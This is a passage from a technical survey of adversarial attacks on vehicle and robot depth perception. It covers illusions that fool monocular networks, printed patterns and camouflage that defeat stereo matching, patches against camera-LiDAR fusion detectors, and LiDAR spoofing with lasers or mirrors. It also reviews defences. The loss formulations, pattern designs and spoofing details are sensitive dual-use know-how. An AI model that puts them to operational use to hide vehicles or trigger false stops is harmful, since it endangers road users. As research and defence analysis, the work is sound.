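With one camera, the remaining option is to train the monocular network not to be fooled. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) collects 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that look three-dimensional. About 80% show outdoor scenes, and about 40% include real people or objects on or near the picture. The researchers outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out the real objects, and took four random crops of every photograph, producing 1,872 pairs of a full view and a crop. The pairs imitate a camera's view of the picture with and without its surroundings.

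They had no measured distances for these places, so they scored how bumpy the estimated depth was. For three neighbouring values, the second difference is the first minus twice the middle plus the last. Values of 5, 6 and 7 give 0, as any even slope does, while 5, 8 and 7 give −4. The researchers rescale the depth inside the outline, compute the size of the second differences there, and add up the largest 10%. Each pair then has two totals, t = (full view, crop), and the Deviation Composite Score is

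DCS = length of the average t + average length of t.

A second measure, the Confusion Composite Score (CCS), is based on how much the average response, rather than the largest responses, differs between the full view and the crop. A flat surface should score low on both measures. In a control with four scenes, the DCS fell from 861 for the original photographs to 54 after the researchers edited out the illusion.

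All the networks Nguyen and colleagues tested had a high DCS, and the crops generally produced more false structure than the full views. But a lower DCS does not always mean a better depth map. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 and its predecessor 495, which they attribute partly to the newer network drawing its false shapes more sharply. Some versions trained for outdoor scenes replaced the painting with a smooth upright slab. A slab can get a low DCS because it has few bumps inside the outline, but a car relying on that depth map would still brake for it.

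The proposed fix adds about 4 million adjustable weights to Depth Anything V2 and keeps the original network frozen as a teacher. Training penalises second differences in the predicted depth inside the outlined illusions and pulls that depth towards planes that fit the surrounding surface. It also penalises any departure from the teacher outside the illusions. After one pass over 421 photographs, the DCS fell from 995 to 59 and the CCS fell by 87%.

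Some of that drop was inevitable because the training penalises almost the same quantity that the score measures. In an ablation, simply retraining the network's encoder lowered the DCS even further, to 28, but the network then chose the nearer of two points correctly only 58.5% of the time on a general test, compared with 96.1% for the full method. Yao and colleagues' real photographs provide better evidence because they were not used in training. On these, the average disparity error fell from 5.81 to 1.75 pixels, close to that of the stereo models, although the true depth was used to fit scale and shift.

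The method still fails on a prominent painted cube and on a photorealistic scene far from the camera. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, and a network that has learned to treat pictures on roads as flat might treat those as flat too. The training probably teaches the network what street art looks like, which should help with chalk drawings but cannot help with a picture whose pixels match a real scene.

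### Moving the camera to test what is there

Ul Karim and colleagues address the problem that a corridor seen through a doorway, in a mirror, on a screen or through a window can produce the same image. Their system, Intervene3D, treats each possibility as a hypothesis and works out which camera movement would distinguish them. The goal is to estimate the distance to the first physical surface, meaning the nearest thing that would stop a probe.

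| Hypothesis | First physical surface | What happens when the camera moves sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Real scene | The objects themselves | Near parts shift more than far parts |
| Screen or print | The panel | Everything shifts as one flat sheet |
| Mirror | The glass | The same shifts as a real scene, but the camera or its operator may appear |
| Window pane | The pane | The same shifts as a real scene, perhaps with a faint reflection |

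The method works as follows:

1. Run a depth network once, on the first image.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate the view after every available movement. In simulation there were 33: shifts of 5 to 30 cm along three axes, rotations of 5° or 10°, and staying still.
3. For each pair of hypotheses and each movement, compute the separation, which is the typical distance in pixels between the two predicted positions of the same points. Points that only one hypothesis makes visible add to it.
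4. Choose the movement whose smallest separation is largest, leaving out pairs that no movement can separate.
5. Take the second image and measure each hypothesis's error e against it. The probability of each hypothesis is multiplied by exp(−e), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
6. Report the winning hypothesis and its surface, or abstain if no available movement can separate the hypotheses still in contention.

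Step 4 matters when there are more than two hypotheses. Suppose one movement separates three pairs of hypotheses by 9, 8 and 0.3 pixels, and another separates them by 3, 3 and 2. Intervene3D chooses the second because it separates every pair by more than the 1-pixel threshold. The first has a larger total separation but leaves one pair undecided.

In simulated scenes with identical first images, this rule answered 61.0% of cases, compared with 43.1% for choosing the largest total, and both were right whenever they answered. Only about 63% of the scenes could be resolved by any allowed movement. The version that uses totals gave confident answers on 76.4% of the unresolvable scenes with abstention switched off, and on none with it switched on. Ul Karim and colleagues point out that the zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same calculation decides which scenes count as unresolvable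 and when the system abstains. With noisy inputs, 99.6% of the system's answers were still right.

The system can also encounter a surface that none of its hypotheses describes. An optional test rejects all the hypotheses if the best one is off by more than 2 pixels. This cut wrong answers on strongly curved mirrors from 56.8% to 12.4%, but it rejected only 4.2% of water-like surfaces, because most of them looked enough like a flat mirror to pass.

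### Twelve networks on real photographs

Ul Karim and colleagues ran twelve released monocular depth networks on 404 photographs from Yao and colleagues' benchmark. They counted a network as fooled if its typical error was larger inside the picture or screen than outside it, a test that can miss a network that is equally wrong everywhere. On average, the networks were fooled in 33.4% of photographs, with a range from 21.8% to 68.3%. Posters fooled them most often (59%), followed by printed sheets (47%), while monitors fooled them in about 12% of cases. A network with 952 million weights was fooled about as often as one with 25 million.

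The mirror test used 123 frames from Mirror3D, a dataset in which people marked each mirror's plane by hand because depth cameras give unreliable readings there. The networks placed the first surface behind the glass in 36.9% of frames on average, and the rate was 19.5% for the best network and 66.7% for the worst.

The researchers then tried to tell a real scene from a flat panel with a stereo camera, which is equivalent to moving one camera 63 mm sideways. They shifted the right image to match the left, once using the network's depth and once using a flat plane. The system abstained when the two results differed by less than 2 grey levels at the median pixel, which happened for 69.8% of the combinations of photograph and network.

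The main reason is geometric. When a camera moves sideways by B, points at distances Z₁ and Z₂ shift relative to each other by fB × |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂|, whereas on a flat panel they would not, once the panel's own movement is subtracted. To reach a difference of δ pixels, the camera must therefore move by more than

B = δ / ( f × |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂| ).

A network might read a poster as a scene with objects at 3.0 m and 3.1 m. If those objects were real, moving a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels sideways by 63 mm would shift them relative to each other by 0.7 pixels, and moving it 20 cm would shift them by 2.2 pixels. The picture's content also matters, because shifting a patch of plain wall by several pixels leaves its brightness unchanged.

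In many photographs, the network also already reported a nearly flat surface, so the two hypotheses predicted nearly the same thing and abstaining did no harm. But two thirds of the photographs that did fool a network also fell below the threshold. This is a limitation more of the test than of stereo, since RAFT-Stereo did well on the same benchmark. A stereo matcher searches over many disparities and combines evidence from neighbouring pixels, while this test compares only two candidate surfaces.

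The system's answers were correct 64% to 73% of the time for three of the four groups of pictures, but only 2.5% of the time for the fourth, where a monitor filled most of the frame. Accuracy was so low there because the system estimates the panel's plane from a ring of pixels around it, and the ring lay on the wall behind the monitor.

### What one larger movement gained

Many of the benchmark's scenes have photographs from several positions, so the researchers treated a second photograph as the result of a movement, rather than moving a camera in response to the system's choice. The typical movement was 20 cm with a 22° rotation. Across 135 picture regions and twelve networks, the median error in the estimated distance to the surface fell from 4.35% to 2.98%, or from about 9 cm to 6 cm for a poster 2 m away. The median error fell for all twelve networks, but the answer was worse than the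 network's own in 9.3% of the 1,620 combinations of region and network.

The system never abstained in this test, but the rates are not directly comparable because this test measured predicted shifts in pixels instead of differences in brightness. In 957 combinations, the surface positions under the two hypotheses were within 2% of each other. In the other 663, the system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, and all its errors were flat panels mistaken for real scenes.

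A much simpler method came close, with a median error of 3.00%, without moving the camera. It used an object detector to find the pictures and screens, then replaced each one with a plane fitted to its surroundings. However, it made the surface worse in 25.8% of combinations, so the main benefit of moving the camera was to avoid unnecessary corrections. The choice of movement made almost no difference, because there were only two hypotheses and nearly any movement could distinguish between them.

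The choice of movement mattered in a hand-held recording of one wall mirror, with three hypotheses under consideration. The researchers fixed a small light to the camera because its reflection would show up in a mirror but not in an opening. Intervene3D's choice gave the right answer in 87.7% of cases, compared with 55.6% for taking the largest movement.

Without such a light, a flat mirror looks the same as an opening into a matching room, however far the camera moves, unless the camera or its operator comes into view. The system abstained on 75.8% of 1,433 mirror regions from indoor videos. The share of surfaces with confident depth estimates more than 10% off fell from 35.3% to 5.0%, entirely because of the abstentions. When the system abstains, a robot still has to decide what to do, and it seems safer to treat the region as solid until another sensor has checked it.

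Someone who knew the method could use a screen that tracks the camera and redraws its picture for each new position. A quarter of the simulated displays worked this way, and moving the camera could not expose them as long as it saw only the picture. An ultrasonic sensor should still measure the right distance, because its echo comes from the panel itself.

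## Surface patterns that mislead stereo matching

Mirrors and glass mislead stereo matching through the way they reflect and transmit light, but a printed pattern can mislead it too. Stereo software finds matching points by comparing colours and patterns, so someone who controls a surface can choose a pattern that causes matching errors.

### How a repeated pattern gives several depths

The simplest form of stereo matching is block matching, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) builds from scratch. The software takes a small window around a pixel in the left image and slides it along the same row of the right image. For each candidate disparity d it computes a cost,

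C(d) = sum over the window of (left pixel − right pixel shifted by d)²

and keeps the disparity with the lowest cost. This works well on random texture, where every window looks different. On a blank wall, all the candidates are equally poor. On a repeated pattern, as *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) points out, several candidates are good and all but one of them are false. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this for a pattern that repeats every s pixels as

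C(d) ≈ C(d + ns), for any whole number n.

Suppose a board with vertical stripes that repeat every 8 cm stands 4 m from the modest stereo pair in the first section (focal length 1000 pixels, cameras 12 cm apart). The board's true disparity is 30 pixels, and its stripes repeat every 20 pixels in the image.

| Match | Disparity | Calculated depth |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe off, towards smaller disparity | 10 pixels | 12 m |
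| Correct | 30 pixels | 4 m |
| One stripe off, towards larger disparity | 50 pixels | 2.4 m |

Moving the board further away doesn't help. At 8 m the disparity and the stripe period both halve, so the first wrong match gives 24 m, again three times the true distance.

The spacing of the cameras affects where false matches can place the board. If the cameras are 5 cm apart, the board at 4 m has a disparity of 12.5 pixels. A match one stripe lower would need a disparity of −7.5 pixels, which no real surface can have, so every false match puts the board too near, the farthest at 1.5 m.

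Most stereo software does not decide each pixel separately. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, divide the work of a typical stereo network into four steps:

1. Extract features from each image.
2. Compare the features at every candidate disparity, which gives a table of costs called the cost volume.
3. Smooth the costs, using neighbouring pixels and the wider scene.
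4. Convert the costs into probabilities and report the average disparity.

The third step often resolves the ambiguity of a repeated pattern, because the edge of the board has only one good match and the smoothing can spread that disparity inwards. The fourth step can add its own error. If a network gives equal probability to disparities of 10 and 30 pixels, it outputs 20, which places the board at 6 m, a depth that neither match supports.

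### Small changes to the images, and two lamps

The first attacks on stereo networks used small colour changes rather than repeated patterns. In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) changed the colour values of both images by at most 0.02, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. They were surprised that this worked, because two images determine the depth of any well-textured surface, so a network should need what it learned in training only for blank or hidden areas.

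The table shows the average D1, the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by both more than 3 pixels and more than 5% of the true value.

| Network | How it compares the two images | No attack | One-step attack | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | Stacks the two sets of features and leaves the comparison to learned filters | 3.3% | 97% | 100% |
| DeepPruner | Matches patches explicitly | 1.2% | 60% | 100% |
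| AANet | Computes the correlation between features | 1.3% | 42% | about 87% |

Random noise of the same size as the attack had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues conclude that networks with explicit matching resist attacks better because a calculated similarity is harder to corrupt than a learned one. The networks' order of robustness fits this explanation, but there were only three networks, they also differed in other ways, and the stronger attack defeated all of them.

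The researchers did not consider this attack practical. It needs full access to the network and about 29 seconds of computing per image pair. It also changes the left and right images differently, whereas a printed surface shows nearly the same colours to both cameras. Two later attacks removed some of these requirements, but both still altered the images digitally. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, made one set of changes that works on many image pairs. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*, used an ordinary image classifier instead of a stereo network to find changes that make the features of matching points differ.

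DoubleStar, a 2021 attack by Zhou and colleagues, worked on real stereo cameras by shining light into them. The attacker aims two projectors at the camera so that each produces the brighter glare in one of the two images. The software then matches these two brighter glares as one object. With the projectors 1 m apart and 4 m from a camera whose lenses are 12 cm apart, the software calculates a depth of 0.43 m. As with the stripes, the software pairs two different things because they look alike.

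A glare attack produced false depth in two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense D415, and made a flying DJI drone stop for an obstacle that was not there. It worked from up to 15 m away at night but only about 8 m by day, because the cameras shorten their exposure in strong light, which weakens the glare and makes the real background clearer.

An attacker who can touch the camera can mislead it without a lamp. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense camera made part of the scene appear as a dense false surface, much closer than the real one, even though the other lens was clean.

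### Gaps that make a printed pattern work

A printed pattern can mislead stereo matching without a projector or access to the camera. Xing and colleagues tested RAFT-Stereo on a simulated patch 7 m away and found that a repeated texture had almost no effect until they left regular gaps between the copies.

| Pattern on the patch | Estimated depth (true depth 7 m) |
|---|---|
| Repeated texture without gaps | 7.1 m |
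| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Both, forming a grid | 14.1 m |

These are single examples, but the averages over many distances follow the same order. The advantage of vertical gaps makes sense because matching runs along the rows of the image, and only vertical gaps interrupt a row. But the ungapped texture also repeats along the row, so the cost equation alone doesn't explain why gaps matter so much. Xing and colleagues say they have not worked out the theory. For similar patterns with holes, Liu and colleagues suggest that the holes break up the surface, so the smoothing step can no longer rely on neighbouring pixels having similar disparities.

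Fixed gaps had little effect when the patch was close to the camera, where a false depth is most dangerous. Xing and colleagues therefore computed the texture and the gaps together, aiming for a disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. To keep the gaps distinct, their loss combines the disparity term with one that pushes each point of the pattern towards pure black or white and another that penalises speckle.

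The test used 40 image pairs from the KITTI road scenes, with a simulated patch of about 0.9 by 1.3 m. The table gives the average disparity error in pixels.

| Network | Berger and colleagues' changes, used as a patch | Fixed grid | DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 3.6 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| STTR, a transformer | 1.3 | 45.3 | 69.3 |

KITTI's cameras are 54 cm apart, so a surface at 5 m, the distance the researchers used, has a disparity of about 78 pixels. An error of 66 pixels in the intended direction reduces that to 12, which would place the surface more than 30 m away. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the first column is a weak baseline, because Berger and colleagues designed their changes for whole images. By this measure, computing the gaps was no better than using a fixed grid on RAFT-Stereo.

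A second score counts only pixels that are both wrong and apparently far away. By that score, 92% of the patch vanished for STTR, compared with 5% for the fixed grid. For the older PSMNet the figure was 55%, well below the 80% that the researchers associate with an object disappearing.

In a rough first physical test, the researchers printed the patch on A3 sheets and photographed it with one phone, moving the phone 30 cm by hand between the left and right pictures. The board still appeared too far away, but the errors were smaller than in simulation, which they blame on the lighting and the hand-made stereo pairs.

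The test on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial camera, is more relevant to robots. Patterns computed for five networks on KITTI images all disturbed the camera's depth map, even when the researchers rotated the patch. The camera's lenses are only about 5 cm apart, so the patterns evidently did not have to be designed for that spacing. However, Xing and colleagues show only pictures, with no error figures or number of trials, and they do not say whether the camera's infrared projector was on. The projector's dots add detail that does not repeat as the printed pattern does, so an attack that works with the projector on would be much more serious.

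### A car painted to match the depth of its surroundings

Making a car appear infinitely far away has a drawback for the attacker, because it leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "merging attack" that uses a camouflage texture over the whole vehicle to give it roughly the same estimated depth as the scene around it.

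To compute it, they need realistic pictures of the painted car from both cameras. Shifting one picture sideways to make the other would be correct only for a flat sheet facing the cameras, since the bonnet and the windscreen of a real car have different disparities. They instead do the following:

1. Take a stereo pair from KITTI that contains a vehicle, and run a 3D object detector to find the vehicle's position, size and heading.
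2. Use the known positions of the two cameras to calculate the distance and viewing angle from each camera to the vehicle.
3. Render a 3D model of the car with the current texture twice, once for each camera, and paste it over the original vehicle in both images.
4. Run the stereo network, calculate the loss and adjust the texture, under varying light and added noise.

The loss compares the car with a ring of background around it. The lower part of a car is close to the road beneath it, while the upper part stands in front of something much further away, so the researchers split the car into two parts and treat each separately:

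merging loss = (car depth − background depth)², upper part + (car depth − background depth)², lower part

Each depth is an average over its region. Two further terms discourage colours that printers cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring points.

Averages are a loose target, since half of a region could be too near and the other half too far. The evaluation is stricter because it looks at single pixels. Zhao and colleagues use three scores, all from 0 to 1:

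- *Hiding error* is the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth differs from the background in the same row by more than a set threshold. A low value means that the car blends in.
- *Coverage* is the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth the texture changed.
- *Collision rate* is the share of simulated drives in which a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, hit the painted vehicle.

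The tests used the CARLA simulator, with the vehicle 3 to 30 m away and facing in all directions. The earlier attacks in the table are two flat patches that other groups designed for stereo networks.

| Network | Hiding error, ordinary paint | Hiding error, merging attack | Collision rate, better of two earlier patches | Collision rate, merging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
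| GA-Net | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| CREStereo | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| AnyStereo | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

There were no collisions when the vehicle had ordinary paint or random noise on it. In the illustrated example, Apollo changed lanes 10 m behind an ordinary car, but kept its speed and lane behind the painted one and drove into it.

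Much of this comes from rendering the texture correctly for both cameras. When Zhao and colleagues reused the left camera's viewpoint for the right image, the texture changed the estimated depth of only 2% of the car, and the hiding error stayed at 0.67. With correct rendering but an older loss that makes the car appear farther away, the texture changed the estimated depth of 52% of the car, and the hiding error fell to 0.41. The merging loss lowered it to 0.06.

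The collision rates are harder to interpret, because the researchers do not say how many drives they ran. They also fuse several perception outputs before Apollo plans its route but do not specify which sensors contributed, so the rates describe a car that relies on stereo depth and can't be carried over to one with LiDAR. The RAFT-Stereo scores are also puzzling, because the share of pixels that stood out from the background fell by 70 percentage points, although the texture changed the estimated depth of only 57% of the car. Either the estimated depth of the background shifted as well, or the 57% figure leaves out small changes.

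The physical test used a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale and 300 stereo pairs taken with two phones. The hiding error was 0.07 to 0.10 with the texture, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 with ordinary paint. KITTI's cameras are 54 cm apart, which would be 1.8 cm at this scale, but the researchers do not report how far apart the phones were. As with the 1:24 model car in the camouflage tests, this is good evidence that the texture still works when printed, but nobody has driven towards a full-size car painted this way.

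### What each attacker has to know

| Attack | Knowledge of the network | Knowledge of the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Small image changes (Wong and colleagues) | Full access | No need for the spacing, but the attacker must alter both images |
| Projected light (Zhou and colleagues) | None | Spacing, to predict the false depth |
| Patch with gaps (Xing and colleagues) | Full access to one network | Calibration data, to place the simulated patch correctly in both images |
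| Merging texture (Zhao and colleagues) | Full access to one network | Positions of both cameras |
| Searched pattern (Liu and colleagues) | Only the output of the target or of a substitute | Calibrated images for the search |

An attacker can measure the spacing of a car's cameras by standing in front of it. The network's internals are harder to get, so it matters whether a pattern made for one network works on another. The merging texture computed for PSMNet had a hiding error of 0.09 on GA-Net, which has a similar design, and 0.13 on RAFT-Stereo, which refines its answer in repeated passes. Zhao and colleagues tested all the textures with the same camera spacing, so their results do not show how well the attack works with a different one.

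Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer for flat patches computed point by point. When they attacked the first step of matching, 61 of 72 pairs of different source and target networks gave a D1 below 0.1 on the patch. Attacks on the later steps transferred even less.

An attack that searches about 44,000 combinations of simple visual properties got better results than attacks that compute the pattern point by point, and it needs only the network's output. On KITTI, its best patterns produced a D1 between 0.62 and 0.90 on the patch for nine networks. One of these networks, Monster, also uses monocular depth and still had a D1 of 0.75. Most of the patterns had repeated blocks, sharp edges and many holes, which fits the idea that stereo networks share weaknesses in matching and smoothing. The attack also distorted the output of three classical algorithms that involve no learning.

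In a road test with cameras 30 cm apart, the D1 error rate on the patch was 0.91 at 2 to 4 m and 0.22 at 8 to 10 m, so the effect was strongest where a moving vehicle has the least time to react. However, D1 counts errors in either direction, and a board that seems too near would cause braking instead of a collision. The vehicle also had no LiDAR to measure the true disparity, so the researchers estimated it by running the same network on copies of the images with the patch filled in a plain colour.

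### Which defences researchers have tested

Neither Xing and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a defence. Most of the evidence on defences comes from retraining. Wong and colleagues retrained PSMNet on a mixture of clean and altered images, which cut its D1 under the original attack from 97% to 2.7%. When they computed a new attack against the retrained network, D1 was 13.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 0.4 percentage points, much less than adversarial training usually causes in image classifiers. Blurring the images made the errors worse.

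Retraining has worked less well against printed patterns. Liu and colleagues first tried adversarial training with computed patches, which left PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo unusable. A third network, Mocha, stayed accurate on clean images but was still vulnerable. The team then trained on random patterns with the three harmful traits. This cut the D1 of the old patterns to about 0.05 or less, but a new search against the retrained networks found others that reached 0.29 to 0.34. These values are an improvement on the original ones of over 0.7, but they mean that about a third of the patch still has the wrong depth.

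*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) reports that no earlier method had effectively defended stereo matching without retraining, and proposes one that averages a network's features over slightly shifted copies of the input. This should help against finely tuned noise, but there is less reason to expect it to help against a board printed with a repeated pattern, because the pattern still repeats after a shift.

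*CNN-based Cost Volume Analysis as Confidence Measure for Dense Matching* (2019) describes how the matching costs of a reliable match have one clear minimum, while those of a repeated pattern typically do not. A system could report areas without a clear minimum as unknown instead of choosing a depth. This would catch the striped board, but not a texture that leads the network to one clear wrong answer.

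Another option is to add a third camera at a different spacing, because the false depths generally change from one pair of cameras to another while the true depth stays the same. For the striped board, the pair 12 cm apart allows depths of 12, 4 and 2.4 m, and the pair 5 cm apart allows 4 and 1.5 m, so only 4 m fits both. The attacks described here all targeted a single pair of cameras, so it is unknown how much harder a third camera would make them.

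## Attacks on detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR

Paint barely affects the timing of a laser pulse, so a pattern that ruins stereo matching leaves LiDAR distances almost unchanged. Even so, researchers have found since about 2021 that printed patterns often affect detectors that use both a camera and LiDAR, for reasons that depend on where the detector combines the two streams of data.

The detectors in this section output 3D boxes, which give an object's position, size and heading in space, rather than rectangles in the image.

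### Where the two streams meet

In a cascaded detector, one sensor decides where the other one's data matter. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, describe how a well-known example, Frustum-PointNet, works:

1. An ordinary image detector draws flat boxes on the camera picture.
2. Each box defines a frustum, the widening slice of space that the camera views through that box.
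3. One network sorts the LiDAR points inside the frustum into car and background, and another fits a 3D box to the car points.

If the image detector in a frustum-based detector misses a car, the whole system misses it, because the later steps never process the car's LiDAR points. Bad LiDAR data can distort the predicted box but is less likely to remove it, because the design assumes that every frustum contains exactly one object.

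In feature-level fusion, a separate network processes each sensor's data, and the detector then merges the resulting features. EPNet, for instance, attaches image features to the LiDAR points. Other models merge the features in a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the ground from above. LiDAR features go straight into the right cells because their positions are known. Camera features first need a distance estimate, which a network infers from the image in the widely used BEVFusion models. The model then combines the features in each cell and passes the result to one detection head. Neither sensor alone can block a detection, but the detector has no separate LiDAR result to fall back on after the merge.

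Decision-level fusion, also called late fusion, runs a complete detector on each stream and compares the resulting boxes. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes the usual rule, which projects the LiDAR box onto the image and counts it as a match if its overlap with the camera's box exceeds a threshold. If the software keeps unmatched boxes, fooling either sensor can create a false object, but if it drops them, fooling either can hide a real one. The same dilemma arises in deciding whether to brake for phantoms and painted walls.

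### Changing only the camera's picture

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, had full access to AVOD, an early feature-fusion detector, and attacked it with faint digital changes to the image alone, leaving the LiDAR data unaltered. The changes hid 94% of 10,920 vehicles and 97% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. A single patch, resized to fit each vehicle, hid 64%, whereas patches of random noise hid none.

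AVOD did use its LiDAR. When Park and colleagues paired the image from one scene with the LiDAR scan from another, the detector still drew the correct box for 91% of the objects in the scan. The sensor a detector follows when ordinary data conflict is therefore a poor guide to which sensor an attacker can use. Creating a false vehicle worked 89% of the time, but the typical change per pixel was more than four times as large as for hiding a real one, and the attack worked only where the LiDAR had recorded something. The researchers accepted that restriction because a designer could easily discard every candidate box that contains no LiDAR points.

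Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, extended this to patches that someone could print, and to six fusion models that were among the best of 2021 and 2022. They first needed to know which parts of the picture mattered. Testing a patch at every position would have taken far too long, so they optimised a mask M together with a pattern p over the whole image x:

altered image = x × (1 − M) + p × M

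loss = average of (detection scores)² + λ × average of M²

The pattern replaces the picture where M is 1 and leaves it unchanged where M is 0. The first term of the loss rewards changes that lower the detector's confidence, and the second penalises every altered area. After thousands of steps, the mask stays high only where changing the image lowers that confidence a lot. Cheng and colleagues called a model "object-sensitive" if the mask was on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and "globally sensitive" otherwise.

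Only the two BEVFusion models, which research groups at MIT and Peking University (PKU) developed separately, were globally sensitive. A patch on the road should hide nearby objects from these models. To fool the others, the attacker has to put the patch on the object itself. The table shows both attacks. The score is the detector's average confidence in the object that carries the patch.

| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Score, no patch | Score, patch on object |
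|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The road patch had no effect on four of the six fusion models. Two of those four, TransFusion and DeepInteraction, lost the most confidence when the patch was on the object. With the patch there, the average score across the six models fell from 0.728 to 0.156. That is a drop of 79%, compared with 90% for the camera-only model, so LiDAR helped a little. Detection of the other objects in the scene hardly changed.

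Cheng and colleagues computed each road patch for one place where the car was standing still, such as a junction. Other road users could come and go, but a patch made for one junction may not work at another.

For the physical test, the researchers photographed people and a patch on a closed road, then substituted these photographs for the front camera images in 30 recorded frames. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which other pedestrians stood in similar positions. The average score for the three pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. This is fair evidence that the printed pattern still works when photographed by a real camera, but the researchers did not record the patch and the people with a camera and LiDAR at the same time.

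### Why correct LiDAR data did not rescue the result

Cheng and colleagues explain the failure with a small model of the merge. Let a₁ and a₂ be image features and b₁, b₂ and b₃ LiDAR features. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of all five:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If a patch changes a₁ by Δ, each fused feature i changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The LiDAR features stay correct, as the depth features did in the colour-and-depth classifier, but the detection head receives only the mixture. If the merge used only a₂ from the image, this attack would fail. The damage therefore depends on the weights. These are trained on scenes where the camera and LiDAR describe the same objects, so training does not push the camera's weights to stay small.

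The model also fits Cheng and colleagues' seemingly odd finding that replacing parts of the LiDAR data with random noise hurt detection much more than doing the same to the images. Random changes mostly cancel out in a sum like the one above, whereas an attacker picks changes that push every term the same way.

The cameras contribute surprisingly little in normal use. On the nuScenes driving benchmark, the Peking University model scored 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with cameras added, a gain of 0.03. The road patch lowered its score by 0.47. The gain and the drop aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of scenes and the patch suited only one place, but wherever such a patch is present, the risk from using cameras is clearly much larger than the benefit.

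It is less certain why the two BEVFusion models were so vulnerable to patches on the road. The reason may be where their detection heads start searching for objects. Both BEVFusion models start from the merged bird's-eye-view features, while TransFusion and DeepInteraction start from LiDAR features and UVTR starts from fixed learned values. A false signal from the road could corrupt BEVFusion's starting points more easily than those of the other models. This matches the split in the table, but with so few models it is only a plausible guess.

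### Attacking the LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, which is 133 nanoseconds for an object 20 m away. An attacker who can predict when the sensor will fire can use a second laser to send a pulse that arrives after the same delay, and the sensor records a point 20 m away where there is only air. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review how researchers have used such pulses, or electromagnetic interference, to create fake vehicles and to erase real ones by overwriting or masking their echoes.

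Newer LiDARs resist spoofing by randomising the firing time or giving each pulse a recognisable fingerprint. Randomising works because a fake point shifts by 15 m if the attacker mispredicts the firing time by 100 nanoseconds, so the points scatter instead of forming a car. Zhang and colleagues add that spoofing is hardest close to the victim, where a real object would return many points, and that faking an object within 5 m of a modern sensor remains difficult.

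A camera should expose a fake car that an attacker creates in an empty lane with false LiDAR points. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this by placing the false points on the same line of sight as a real car. The camera image shows a car in that direction, but a single camera does not measure how far away it is.

In late fusion, the matching rule limits how far the fake can move. Suppose the real car is 18 m away and the rule requires an overlap of 0.5. A fake car of the same size at distance Z appears 18/Z times as wide and as tall. If the two boxes share a centre, their overlap is the square of the smaller distance divided by the larger, so the fake passes between about 12.7 m and 25.5 m. A higher threshold narrows that range but also rejects more real cars whose boxes are slightly off.

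Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, attacked LiDAR without a laser, using flat mirrors that cost about 60 dollars in total. A mirror turned away from the sensor sends the beams elsewhere, so an object behind it can vanish from the scan. A mirror angled towards another surface creates a phantom object behind the glass, as it does for stereo cameras. If a mirror 6 m away reflects the beams onto the victim car's own side, the car detects a false obstacle roughly 12 m ahead. In real tests, a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, made false emergency stops. The researchers suggest sensor fusion as a possible defence, but it may be weak here, since a camera facing the same mirror would also record an object at the same apparent position.

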